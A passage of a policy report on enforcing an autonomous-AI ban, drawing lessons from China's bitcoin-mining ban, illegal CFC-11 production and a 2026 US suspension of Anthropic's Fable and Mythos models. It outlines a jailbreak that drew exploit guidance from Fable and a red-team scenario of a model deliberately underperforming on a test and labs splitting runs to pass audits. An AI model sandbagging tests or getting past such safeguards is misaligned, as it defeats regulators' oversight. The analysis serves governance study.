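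What the case can prove depends on how much of the mining was tolerated by officials, because mines they sheltered count as a state programme rather than leakage. If Beijing could have closed the remaining mines but had other priorities, the surviving 12 or 14 per cent is weak evidence of how it would enforce a ban it considered vital. The summer of 2021 is better evidence of its ability to enforce a ban, because the leadership was paying attention then.

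Venezuela is a clearer case of selective enforcement. Its government reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet its estimated hashrate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s in the next figures. Philpot quotes an analyst who believes the state runs most of Venezuela's mining, on power the national grid can't use, while the police pursue private miners who draw on the residential supply.

### Where the miners went

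Much of the mining that left China went to the United States, where it was legal. American hashrate had already grown from 15.74 to 26.18 EH/s in the first half of 2021, and it reached 42.74 EH/s in August and 70.97 EH/s in January 2022. The August figure may include some miners in China who were using American connections to hide their location. But China had reappeared in the data by January, so disguise is unlikely to account for much of the gain. Fortune's *That Bitcoin 'hash crash' that happened when China cracked down on mining?* (2021) attributed the recovery in world hashrate by early September to displaced Chinese miners. Nobody knows how many of the machines in America had come from China and how many were new.

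Autocracies took in miners as well. Kazakhstan's share of the network rose from 8.2 per cent in April 2021 to 18.1 per cent in August. Then its power supply failed repeatedly, the government cut off the internet for a week during unrest, and officials raised taxes and acted against unregistered miners. Its share fell to 13.22 per cent by January 2022, and by mid-2026 the country was no longer in the top ten. Russia's share rose after the ban, fell to 4.66 per cent by January 2022 and stood at 17.2 per cent in the 2026 Hashrate Index figures. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that cheap power, room to install machines and favourable state laws drew miners to parts of the United States such as Georgia, Texas and Kentucky. Democracy itself may have mattered little, except that predictable law appealed to miners who had just had to shut down in China.

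American miners would have profited even if no Chinese machines had moved to the United States. The network was paying out about 900 bitcoin a day regardless of how many people were mining, so fewer miners would be sharing the same reward. Fred Thiel, the chief executive of the American company Marathon Digital, told The Information during the crackdown, "I hate to say it, but it's good for us."

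The ban slightly reduced China's relative power. Bitcoin earns money but doesn't design weapons or speed up research, and Beijing considered the industry it was giving up nearly worthless. China also acted alone. Under an agreed ban on autonomous AI, the United States would be closing illegal laboratories too, and developers who fled China would look for the country with the weakest enforcement. If democracies were the weak enforcers, a strict autocracy would add to their leakage by driving its own offenders abroad. The earlier calculation treated L<sub>D</sub> and L<sub>A</sub> as independent, but judging by the Chinese miners, a crackdown in one country can raise leakage in another.

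Governments can try to extend a ban to people who move abroad. China's 2026 notice forbids Chinese entities, and foreign entities they control, from issuing virtual currencies abroad without approval. Liao and colleagues explain that companies had been using offshore vehicles to get around the earlier rules. The provision covers issuing currencies rather than mining, but the Chinese government could write a similar one for AI developers who moved to Singapore or California. It would be easier to enforce against people who still had family and property in China than against people who had neither.

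### How far mining resembles AI

Bitcoin mining is unusually easy to scatter. Each machine works independently, so an owner can divide a mine among a hundred sheds and lose hardly any output. The machines are also easy to move. In 2020, before the ban, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 per cent over the rainy season as miners moved from Xinjiang to use cheap hydropower, according to Rauchs. Because miners were already used to moving across the country every year, they were well prepared to operate in secret.

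Training a large AI model is much less portable than mining. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack thousands of them into one place with very fast connections. Better methods for training across distant sites could loosen this requirement, but for now an illegal run at the frontier would need a large building full of scarce chips. *Mining Faces AI Competition* (Frances, 2026) cites estimates from the investment firm CoinShares that AI infrastructure costs $8 million to $15 million per megawatt, against $700,000 to $1 million for mining. Mining also tolerates interruptions that much AI work doesn't. A developer can save a half-finished training run and resume it later, but switching off for every inspection, as some miners in Xinjiang may have done, would leave very expensive equipment idle.

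Running a finished model resembles bitcoin mining more closely than training one does. It takes only a few chips, separate copies don't need to communicate, and the operator can put them almost anywhere with electricity. The survival of Chinese mining therefore suggests that once trained models were in circulation, even a determined crackdown would leave many copies running. An autocracy could probably stop large private training runs more completely than China stopped mining.

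AI would be harder to police than mining in one way, because the same chip can run tool AI at one time and autonomous AI at another. The Chinese planners told officials to distinguish mining from lawful cloud computing and data processing, and to stop miners from passing off their projects as part of the digital economy. Officials can usually tell from the equipment, since a bitcoin mining machine is useless for almost anything else. An inspector who finds a hall full of AI chips would still have to find out what they were running, and a pledge like the ones Shanghai collected would help only if the operator were honest. Chip licences of the kind Aguirre proposes wouldn't by themselves reveal what the computation was for. Chinese officials couldn't switch off mining machines remotely, which is partly why they targeted the power supply.

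Beijing saw little use in bitcoin and blamed it for fatal accidents in coal mines, yet some officials still put revenue ahead of enforcing the ban. Autonomous AI could be worth far more to a local government or an army, so officials would be more tempted to shelter it, unless the leadership feared the technology enough to watch them closely.

Outsiders would also know much less about illegal AI than about illegal mining. Bitcoin's total hashrate is public, yet researchers reported China's share as zero when it was probably about a fifth. There is no such public total for AI computation. A foreign government would have to estimate illegal AI in China from chip sales, power use, satellite images and defectors' accounts.

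## Illegal CFC-11 production in eastern China

Illegal makers of the gas CFC-11 could not hide where it came from as the bitcoin miners did, by routing internet traffic through servers in other countries. Factories once used CFC-11 as a refrigerant and to form the bubbles in insulating foam. Its chlorine destroys the ozone layer, which protects people from the sun's ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, governments agreed to end production by 2010. China promised to outlaw such chemicals when it joined in 1991, according to Reuters (2018). Because a treaty required this ban, it is closer to an agreed ban on autonomous AI than the mining ban, which China chose on its own.

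### A gas that declined too slowly

Governments reported almost no production after 2006, so the only CFC-11 still reaching the air should have been seeping out of old foam and refrigerators. These held about 1.42 million tonnes in 2008, and emissions should have fallen as that store ran down. Instead, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated that emissions held steady at 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012, then rose by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or about a quarter, to an average of 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year in 2014 to 2016.

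The evidence came from remote measuring stations:

- After 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 in the air fell only about half as fast as before.
- The difference between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50 per cent. Air mixes slowly across the equator, so new emissions in the north widen this difference.
- At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn readings of CFC-11 began to rise and fall together with those of other industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large quantities.

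Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was making CFC-11 again after considering two other explanations for its slower decline. The first was a change in stratospheric circulation, which would let more of the gas survive because CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere. After running atmospheric simulations, they acknowledged that the true increase in emissions might be as much as 50 per cent smaller, but no simulation with constant emissions reproduced the growing difference between the hemispheres. The second was leakage from old foam, which was unlikely because the leak rate would have had to double in fifteen years.

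### Tracing the plumes to Shandong and Hebei

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, found much of the source using measurements from stations at Gosan, on South Korea's Jeju Island, and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Both stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 whenever polluted air from nearby industrial regions passed over, and the spikes had been growing since 2013.

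A spike shows that there is a source upwind but not where. To locate it, researchers divide the map into patches and use weather records to simulate how the wind carried air to the station. For each reading they then have an equation:

y<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> H<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>j</sub> + error

Here y<sub>i</sub> is the height of the spike above the clean background, x<sub>j</sub> is the unknown emission from patch j, and H<sub>ij</sub> is how much one unit emitted in that patch would raise the reading. A single reading can't separate two sources, but readings taken in different winds can. Suppose a unit from province P raises Monday's reading by 2 and Tuesday's by 1, while a unit from province Q raises only Tuesday's, by 3. If the readings are 8 and 10, P must have emitted 4 units and Q 2. The real calculation finds the map of emissions that best fits years of readings.

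The best-fitting maps showed that annual CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was 40 to 60 per cent of the worldwide increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (2019). The researchers found no significant increase in any other country in eastern Asia, and most stations in Europe and North America recorded the expected gradual decline.

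Under this ban, then, scientists found more leakage in an autocracy than in the democracies whose air they could check, the reverse of what the argument about uneven enforcement assumes. But the comparison is incomplete. China is the world's largest consumer of polyurethane foam, so its firms had more reason to cheat, and nobody was measuring emissions from India, much of Africa or South America in the same detail. The two island stations mainly detect emissions from a part of China with roughly 35 per cent of its population. *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, written for Dialogue Earth by members of the research team, says they could not have solved the puzzle if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south.

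### What Beijing did once outsiders had noticed

China had taken some action against CFC-11 before 2018. The authorities seized 84 tonnes in 14 cases between 2010 and the middle of 2018, according to official figures reported by China Daily. But the extra emissions from eastern China in 2014 to 2017 alone came to about 28,000 tonnes, more than 300 times as much.

The response to the exposure was fast. Montzka and colleagues published in May 2018, and UN Environment (2018) noted that by late June the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had pointed to eight factories in China. On 3 August the Ministry of Ecology and Environment announced that it would send inspectors to foam companies nationwide and have local authorities carry out their own checks. Yoshimoto (2018) reports that the ministry also planned to verify the local checks, apparently because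 it doubted it could trust them. By the end of the month, inspectors had visited more than 1,100 companies, according to *Potential ozone-depleting substances found during company inspections* (Hou, 2018).

Inspectors found CFC-11 in the raw materials of only ten of the 1,172 companies in the official count for the second half of 2018. Yet Caixin Global's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019) reports that when EIA's undercover investigators contacted 25 foam makers and suppliers, 21 replied and 18 of those admitted using it. EIA's sample was small and far from random, and it may have reached firms that were especially willing to sell. But the inspectors arrived after weeks of international publicity, which gave offenders time and reason to remove their CFC-11.

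They also destroyed two production sites and seized 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11. In the summer of 2019, eleven working groups inspected the main provinces again. An unannounced visit to a company called Minghe showed that it had used 849.5 tonnes in three years, according to the refrigeration trade site Cooling Post. At that rate, it would take about 25 such companies to use 7,000 tonnes a year, and more to emit that much, since much of the gas stays in the foam at first. EIA argues in *China’s first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases* that the production sites discovered so far were too small to explain the estimated output.

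CFC-11 emissions nevertheless fell. The figures below, in gigagrams a year, are from *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) by NOAA, the American government agency that runs some of the monitoring stations.

| Period | World emissions | Eastern China's emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (to 2018 for the world) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

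Eastern China's emissions fell by 10 ± 3 gigagrams, or 60 ± 30 per cent of the worldwide fall. Given that wide range, a large part of the fall could have happened elsewhere, possibly including other parts of China, but scientists have not identified where.

A. R. Ravishankara, an atmospheric scientist who worked on neither study, told Science News that "China clearly took action". The timing makes it hard to say how much of the fall was due to the crackdown. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce CFC-12 alongside it. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 dropped one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests production in eastern China was already declining in 2017 or early 2018, before the exposure. The central inspection teams fighting smog in the same provinces may have frightened some producers, but this is a guess.

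Some illegal production may also have continued. NOAA estimates that emissions in 2019 were still 2 to 24 gigagrams higher than they would have been without it. A United Nations assessment cited in Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* implies an even larger excess, since it put the expected leakage from old products about two-thirds below the observed emissions. The illegal foam is also still in people's walls, where it will slowly leak CFC-11 regardless of enforcement. It added an estimated 75 gigagrams (range 46 to 112) to the CFC-11 stored in products in eastern China.

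### Why the factories had so little to fear

Using banned CFC-11 was profitable for foam makers. Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”*, an account of EIA's findings, reports that one company representative said the legal substitute, HCFC-141b, cost 1,000 yuan (about $150) more per tonne. Fines ranged from 5,000 yuan to 1 million yuan. If one tonne of CFC-11 replaces one tonne of HCFC-141b, a firm saved enough to cover the minimum fine after 5 tonnes, and Minghe's 849.5 tonnes would have saved it about 850,000 yuan, most of the maximum fine. The treaty may have increased the temptation to use CFC-11, because 2013 was also the first year in which it restricted the supply of substitutes like HCFC-141b. If a ban on autonomous AI came with tight limits on tool AI, some developers might similarly decide that they had little to gain by complying.

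Firms also had help from local officials. A company representative told EIA that local officers would phone before a check by the municipal environmental bureau and tell him to shut the factory. Staff at an insulation plant in Hebei described similar warnings about inspectors from the central government. Another factory kept a stock of the legal chemical just to show visitors. These are anecdotes collected by a campaign group, but the people who told them had little to gain by inventing them.

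A foam factory brings growth, which Beijing rewards local leaders for, while the damage to the ozone layer affects the whole world. The environmental bureau usually depends on the same local leaders for its budget and staff, so an inspector who closed a profitable plant could hurt his own superiors. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which the person who carries out an order has different interests from the person who gave it. In a democracy, independent courts, local newspapers and campaigners can sometimes expose such arrangements, but China's central government largely has to discover them itself.

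Beijing tends to enforce its rules through campaigns, in which it picks a problem, sends inspectors who bypass the local authorities, and punishes some offenders as a warning. Firms that expect the inspectors to leave have good reason to hide their materials and wait. Beijing targeted CFC-11 only because foreign scientists drew attention to it.

It seems fairer to count most of the CFC-11 as leakage than as a state programme. Work that officials shelter would normally count as a state programme, but these officials acted against Beijing's instructions, and the central government gained no capability it could use against a rival. The effect on relative power was tiny, since the foam makers saved a little money and every country shared the harm.

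### From foam factories to AI laboratories

The earlier example of officials hiding smog in Hebei and Shandong comes from a 2025 red-team of ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, an exercise in finding the plan's weak points. Its author expects AI laboratories to receive the same protection. The author draws the smog example from personal experience and cites no study, but the CFC-11 investigators independently heard about tip-offs in Hebei, which gives the example some support.

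The author also doubts that China could have the independent regulator that ControlAI wants, and points to failed attempts to regulate the power sector independently in the early 2000s. The regulator that blocked Ant Group's listing could probably do so only because the leadership wanted the company stopped, so that case doesn't show independence either. The red-team quotes a 2025 report on Chinese AI safety that describes current AI enforcement as campaign-style and "selective and uneven".

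In one of its scenarios, a regulator under pressure overlooks small things, such as an under-reported training run or a test on which a model deliberately does badly. By the time a laboratory is close to superintelligence, the regulator is either ignorant or complicit. In another, a laboratory trains several models below the computation threshold on grey-market chips, passes an audit and then merges them into something much more capable. The separate models serve the same purpose as the foam maker's stock of legal chemicals. A laboratory could also easily keep a harmless tool AI running for the inspectors.

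The comparison is weaker for the largest laboratories, because China has only a few leading AI companies and the national leadership follows them closely. CFC-11 came from small and medium-sized workshops that most officials in Beijing had never heard of. Protection by local officials would matter more for second-tier laboratories in provinces whose governments are eager to have one, and for data centres whose owners don't ask what their customers are doing.

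The red-team doesn't conclude that an agreement with China is hopeless, and its author thinks the United States and the leading AI companies may currently be the bigger obstacle. It recommends aiming for competent regulators and outside inspection instead of independent regulators, as in Chinese civil nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency works alongside regulators inside Party-led ministries. The CFC-11 case mostly supports this recommendation. Chinese regulators were no more independent in 2019 than in 2015, but by then outsiders had measured the problem and Beijing had decided to deal with it.

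### Could anything do for AI what the atmosphere did for CFC-11?

Making foam with CFC-11 unavoidably releases some of the gas, and the wind carries it to other countries, which can measure it without China's permission. Even workshops that no inspector would ever find added to the total emissions. Because nobody could lawfully make the gas, an unexplained increase was itself evidence of a violation.

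For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably electricity use and the resulting heat. A satellite can detect a hot building, but lawful tool AI heats a building just as much as autonomous AI does. Illegal projects could also be small. A cluster running at Aguirre's proposed speed limit needs around 10,000 chips, by his conversion. At an assumed 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, it would draw 15 megawatts, less than 1 per cent of what the surviving Chinese bitcoin mines appear to use. With so many lawful data centres being built, nobody could establish a normal level of power use and notice a deviation from it.

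Autonomous AI might also be detectable from its actions. If an illegal system in one country defrauds banks or breaks into networks in another, the victims can study the attack without the first government's consent. This is closer to the CFC-11 case, in which emissions from eastern China drifted over Jeju. But the operators can disguise the attack's origin, and investigators may struggle to prove that software rather than a person carried it out. A laboratory that used its system only to design chips or write code would produce no such evidence.

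Finished models leave the weakest trace. Copying one uses almost no energy, and a thousand hidden copies don't add up to anything a distant instrument can measure. Governments could make chips report their use, but that would require the suspected government's cooperation. The stations on Jeju and Hateruma could detect CFC-11 from eastern China without China's cooperation.

The CFC-11 investigation was slow, even with an excellent signal. Emissions began to rise in 2013, and scientists announced the increase in 2018 and located the source of about half of it in 2019. The delay was tolerable because NOAA expects the lasting damage to the ozone layer to be limited if the reductions hold. Six years would be far too long to find an illegal AI model, because thousands of people could have copies by then.

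## The suspension of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026

A government can act much faster when it already knows who has a model and where it runs. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company had shut off its two most capable systems for every customer worldwide. Bitcoin mining and CFC-11 showed how badly an autocracy can fail to enforce a ban. The suspension is evidence about democracies, which the argument assumes are worse than autocracies at controlling private actors.

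### What the letter demanded and what Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, three days earlier. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block requests that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer networks. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them.

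An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that officials first asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter only after that failed. The letter's main sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "'foreign person' wherever located". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

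Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the letter didn't require it to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality. The company's older models stayed available.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Release to selected partners |
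| 12 June | Withdrawn worldwide | Withdrawn worldwide |
| 26 June | Still withdrawn | Commerce lets listed companies and agencies back in |
| 30 June | Licence requirement ends | Licence requirement ends |
| 1 July | Public access returns | Available to a set of US organisations, with others to follow |

Eighteen days passed between the first letter and the letter that ended the licence requirement (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable's users waited 19 days to regain access, and approved Mythos users waited about two weeks.

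The dispute ended in a deal. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised the government early access to future frontier models, and Lutnick kept the right to change the licence terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

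The order worked even though the two sides never agreed on how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, compared it to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed it in an open letter.

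### A doubtful legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell one company, confidentially and without public rulemaking, that it needs a licence to export something. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter to Anthropic cited two powers. One concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and the other allows "interim controls" on emerging technology under a 2018 law. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before.

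U.S. export rules probably do not cover remote access to Anthropic's models. When someone in Paris sends a prompt to Fable, the model stays on the company's servers and only the answer crosses the border. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export rules have not traditionally covered the remote use of American software, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them.

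Foreigners inside the United States raise a separate difficulty. The rules treat the "release" of technology to them as an export to their home country, but a person who chats with a model never sees its weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can partly rebuild a model by "distillation", sending it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this reply weak because the rules on release to foreigners exempt the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can partly recover the source code from it.

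Washington therefore shut down a major commercial product on a contestable reading of the law. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress demanded the legal authority and technical evidence for the order. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the order stayed in place until Anthropic and the government settled. If Congress wrote an agreed ban into law, officials would have much firmer authority than Lutnick had. But courts would also have years to narrow a permanent ban, and the 18 days this order lasted were too short for that.

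### How far the case generalises

The suspension suggests that the enforcement gap is small or absent for very large developers. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic's latest funding round valued it at $965 billion. The American intervention was at least as abrupt as China's blocking of Ant Group's stock market listing. In both cases, the government was dealing with one famous company and knew whom to contact.

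Anthropic was fairly easy to pressure. It had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law, though it said this process did not meet that standard. It had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and few companies want to risk a criminal case just before selling shares. A company with less to lose might have kept serving Americans or asked a judge to suspend the order. But even Anthropic refused the informal request and complied only with the formal order.

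On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. It complied with a request, without waiting for a letter, two weeks after Anthropic had its models suspended for turning one down. OpenAI also said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", so its cooperation may have depended on the arrangement being short.

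The order also required less than a ban on autonomous AI would. Anthropic had to stop giving foreigners access, but it could retain the models and keep developing their successors. A halt to a service is also easier to verify than a halt to training, because customers notice within minutes when a service disappears, while a laboratory that secretly continues a training run looks much the same from outside as one that has stopped. The June case is therefore good evidence that Washington can halt deployment, but weaker evidence that it could halt development.

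Keeping a popular product off the market for years would be harder than keeping it off for 18 days. Rozenshtein thinks both sides wanted a quick settlement, the government because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. An official told Axios that President Trump "does not want to hurt the industry". Critics quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) complained that the shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. That complaint would be weaker if China had accepted the same ban, unless Americans believed China was cheating.

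Part of the apparent success came from confusion. Dodge and Hochberg say it is unclear whether the controls covered the use of the models, the models themselves, or both. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to look for internal tools that might call the models automatically, and to be ready to block them until the scope became clearer. Americans lost access that the letter had not forbidden. Earlier, this report counted such over-compliance, in which people give up lawful activity for fear of punishment, as a cost to the autocracy. A vague order with criminal penalties can also cause it in a democracy, where it adds to c<sub>D</sub>.

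The government also seems to have singled out Anthropic. Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already in a dispute with the company, publicly celebrated the order. Whether or not hostility played a part, a government that enforces a ban most strictly against companies it dislikes will be tempted to enforce it leniently against companies it favors. Similar leniency reportedly let people close to the Party keep their bitcoin mines running in Xinjiang.

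### The White House accord

On 29 September Washington tried a much gentler approach. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes its four layers:

- technical controls on each company's models, including controls to keep them from hacking into other systems
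- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the board to see that the company fixes whatever the others find

The accord is not legally binding, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and could dismiss a strict one without breaking the law.

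The accord may still be useful. Auditors could find a problem before anyone outside does, and the text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. But it prohibits nothing, and Anthropic's refusal in June shows that a request can achieve little when a company thinks the government has its facts wrong. A ban would need something closer to Lutnick's June letter, backed by a proper statute. Representative Ted Lieu was one of the four members of Congress who questioned that letter, but he evidently does not oppose shutdown powers as such. In July he introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" with Representative Nathaniel Moran, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

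All these measures target a handful of companies. The accord has six corporate signatories, and a regulator could visit them all in a week. Far more people could run autonomous AI on already published models, and nobody has a list of them.

### Why a government can withdraw Fable but not a published model

Fable 5 is a hosted model, which means it runs on computers that Anthropic controls. Users send prompts and receive answers, but they never receive the weights. To withdraw the model, Anthropic only has to stop processing prompts.

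With an open-weight model, the user downloads the weights once and runs them on their own chips. The developer has no further involvement and usually can't tell who the user is or what they are doing. A government can order the developer to delete the original file and websites to remove their copies. Those orders would stop some new downloads, but they wouldn't affect the copies people already have, which can themselves be copied.

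It takes little to turn such a model into autonomous AI. An "agent" is a model plus an ordinary program that runs in a loop. The program gives the model a goal, asks for the next step, carries it out (by running a command or opening a web page, for instance), reports the result, and asks again. Many such programs are free. Whether the same weights count as tool AI or autonomous AI depends on whether a person approves each step, so a government couldn't identify offenders even if it knew who had downloaded the weights.

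Hosting also lets a company repair a model and watch how people use it. Anthropic fixed the jailbreak by putting a new classifier in front of Fable, and every user got it whether they wanted it or not. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to look for misuse. Someone running the weights on a private machine can leave the classifier out and keep no records.

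An autocracy faces the same problem. China could block foreign download sites and jail people for possessing forbidden models, and the threat of jail would deter many. Chinese police can search homes more freely than American police, but they first need to know which home to search. Electricity bills wouldn't help them much, because a machine with eight AI chips would draw about 12 kilowatts at the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car.

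American export law largely does not restrict published models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that they have escaped licensing because nobody can practically contain them after publication. Anthropic says that Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable and produced the same demonstration of an attack. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models. If Anthropic is right, the US government spent 18 days withholding a capability that people could already run on their own computers. The members of Congress asked Lutnick about this possibility.

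Hosted models can also be copied. Fable was public for three days before the shutdown, long enough for a rival to collect its answers for distillation, and no order could retrieve them. Someone might also steal the weights. But both methods take effort and may fail, whereas anyone can download a published model.

### What scattered users would add to national power

Most of the leakage under a ban would probably come from these dispersed users, but their effect on relative power is less clear. If, for example, 10,000 people in a democracy each ran banned agents on eight chips, together they would have 80,000 chips, as many as a large training cluster. They couldn't train a leading model on chips scattered across 10,000 buildings, but they could run existing models around the clock to do a great deal of programming, bookkeeping or fraud.

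Some of this would make the country richer. A small firm might let an agent handle its orders and save a salary. But the firm couldn't advertise that it used an agent, expand openly or cite the savings to get a bank loan. The government couldn't direct the work to its own ends, because it wouldn't know who was running the agents. If it found these people and hired them instead of prosecuting them, they would become part of a state programme.

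A rival would also gain little from capturing this kind of leakage, because it already has the same files. It could learn from improvements that users share, such as better agent software, but so could every other country. For published models, k is therefore close to zero, and the outcome depends on v, which could easily be negative if fraud is the most profitable use.

The models would also become outdated if the ban stopped companies from publishing better ones. Illegal users would have only the models available when the ban began, plus their own modifications. Chinese open models already trail the best American ones. Thousands of hobbyists with old models would do little to help a country's leading companies and armed forces catch up with rivals at the frontier. This could change if training becomes so cheap that small groups can build strong models themselves, as Aguirre fears.

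Cyberattacks are the most likely exception, since a few people can do a lot of damage with one good technique. But Anthropic says the demonstration that Kimi matched was routine defensive work that exposed none of Mythos's special capabilities. If so, people with published models still lacked the Mythos capabilities that would matter most to a government.

### When governments buy from the companies they police

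The reply that power depends on state programmes holds only if a government's AI is separate from its companies' AI, and in the United States the two overlap considerably. Dodge and Hochberg report that Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. They conclude that one private firm can now produce offensive cyber capability beyond what states can achieve. They also note that reviewers had checked only about 198 of the findings by hand, which is a reason for caution. States keep their best techniques secret, so outsiders cannot properly compare state and private capabilities.

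The government nevertheless wanted Mythos back quickly. Commerce restored access to government agencies among the first users, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss had held back allies' cyber capabilities. Washington's action against a private company had temporarily weakened its own side.

A company's capability doesn't automatically belong to its government. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration put the company on a national security blacklist, and Anthropic sued. The Commerce Department could cut off foreigners' access to Mythos with a letter, but the Pentagon couldn't get the terms it wanted even after the blacklisting. An estimate of American state power should therefore include some of Anthropic's work,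 but not all of it.

The June settlement moved some of that work closer to the state. Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to its most advanced models, technical staff to work beside government evaluators, and a significant amount of computing for government testing and research. Strict policing of private developers can thus give a government more resources, as long as the developers stay in business. If a ban closed them, Washington would lose a supplier, unless it exempted companies working on government contracts. Such an exemption would be selective enforcement, with the contractors serving as the state programme.

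In China the links are closer, at least in law and policy. Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. Dodge and Hochberg add that Beijing uses every tool of state power to give its own companies an advantage. These rules and policies establish what the state may ask for, but they are poor evidence of what companies deliver, and a company that sells abroad has good commercial reasons to limit its ties to the army. Still, a Chinese developer that refused a military request as openly as Anthropic did could hardly expect a court to protect it.

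In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored Chinese group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about thirty targets. The model carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign by itself, and roughly four intrusions succeeded. Lutnick justified the June order with a similar fear, that military intelligence in China or Russia might use Mythos and Fable. A hosted model can evidently strengthen a rival even while its weights stay in America, but its owner can at least cut off the rival's access.

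If the American and Chinese governments both closed their private laboratories and then cheated, China would probably recover more of what it had lost. It could move the engineers and models into a military facility and expect most people to comply. The American government could offer contracts, but it would need money from Congress, some engineers would refuse, and others might talk to journalists. China would then gain from the ban even if no private actor in America broke it.

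## Controlled exports that leaked to the Soviet Union and China

Companies in democracies have sometimes sold rival states goods that their governments had banned them from selling. In the early 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company helped a Soviet shipyard make quieter submarine propellers. Since 2022, smugglers have taken large numbers of American AI chips into China. Both cases support the claim that leaks from a democracy can strengthen an autocracy, and the chip case allows a rough estimate of how much.

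### A committee without a treaty

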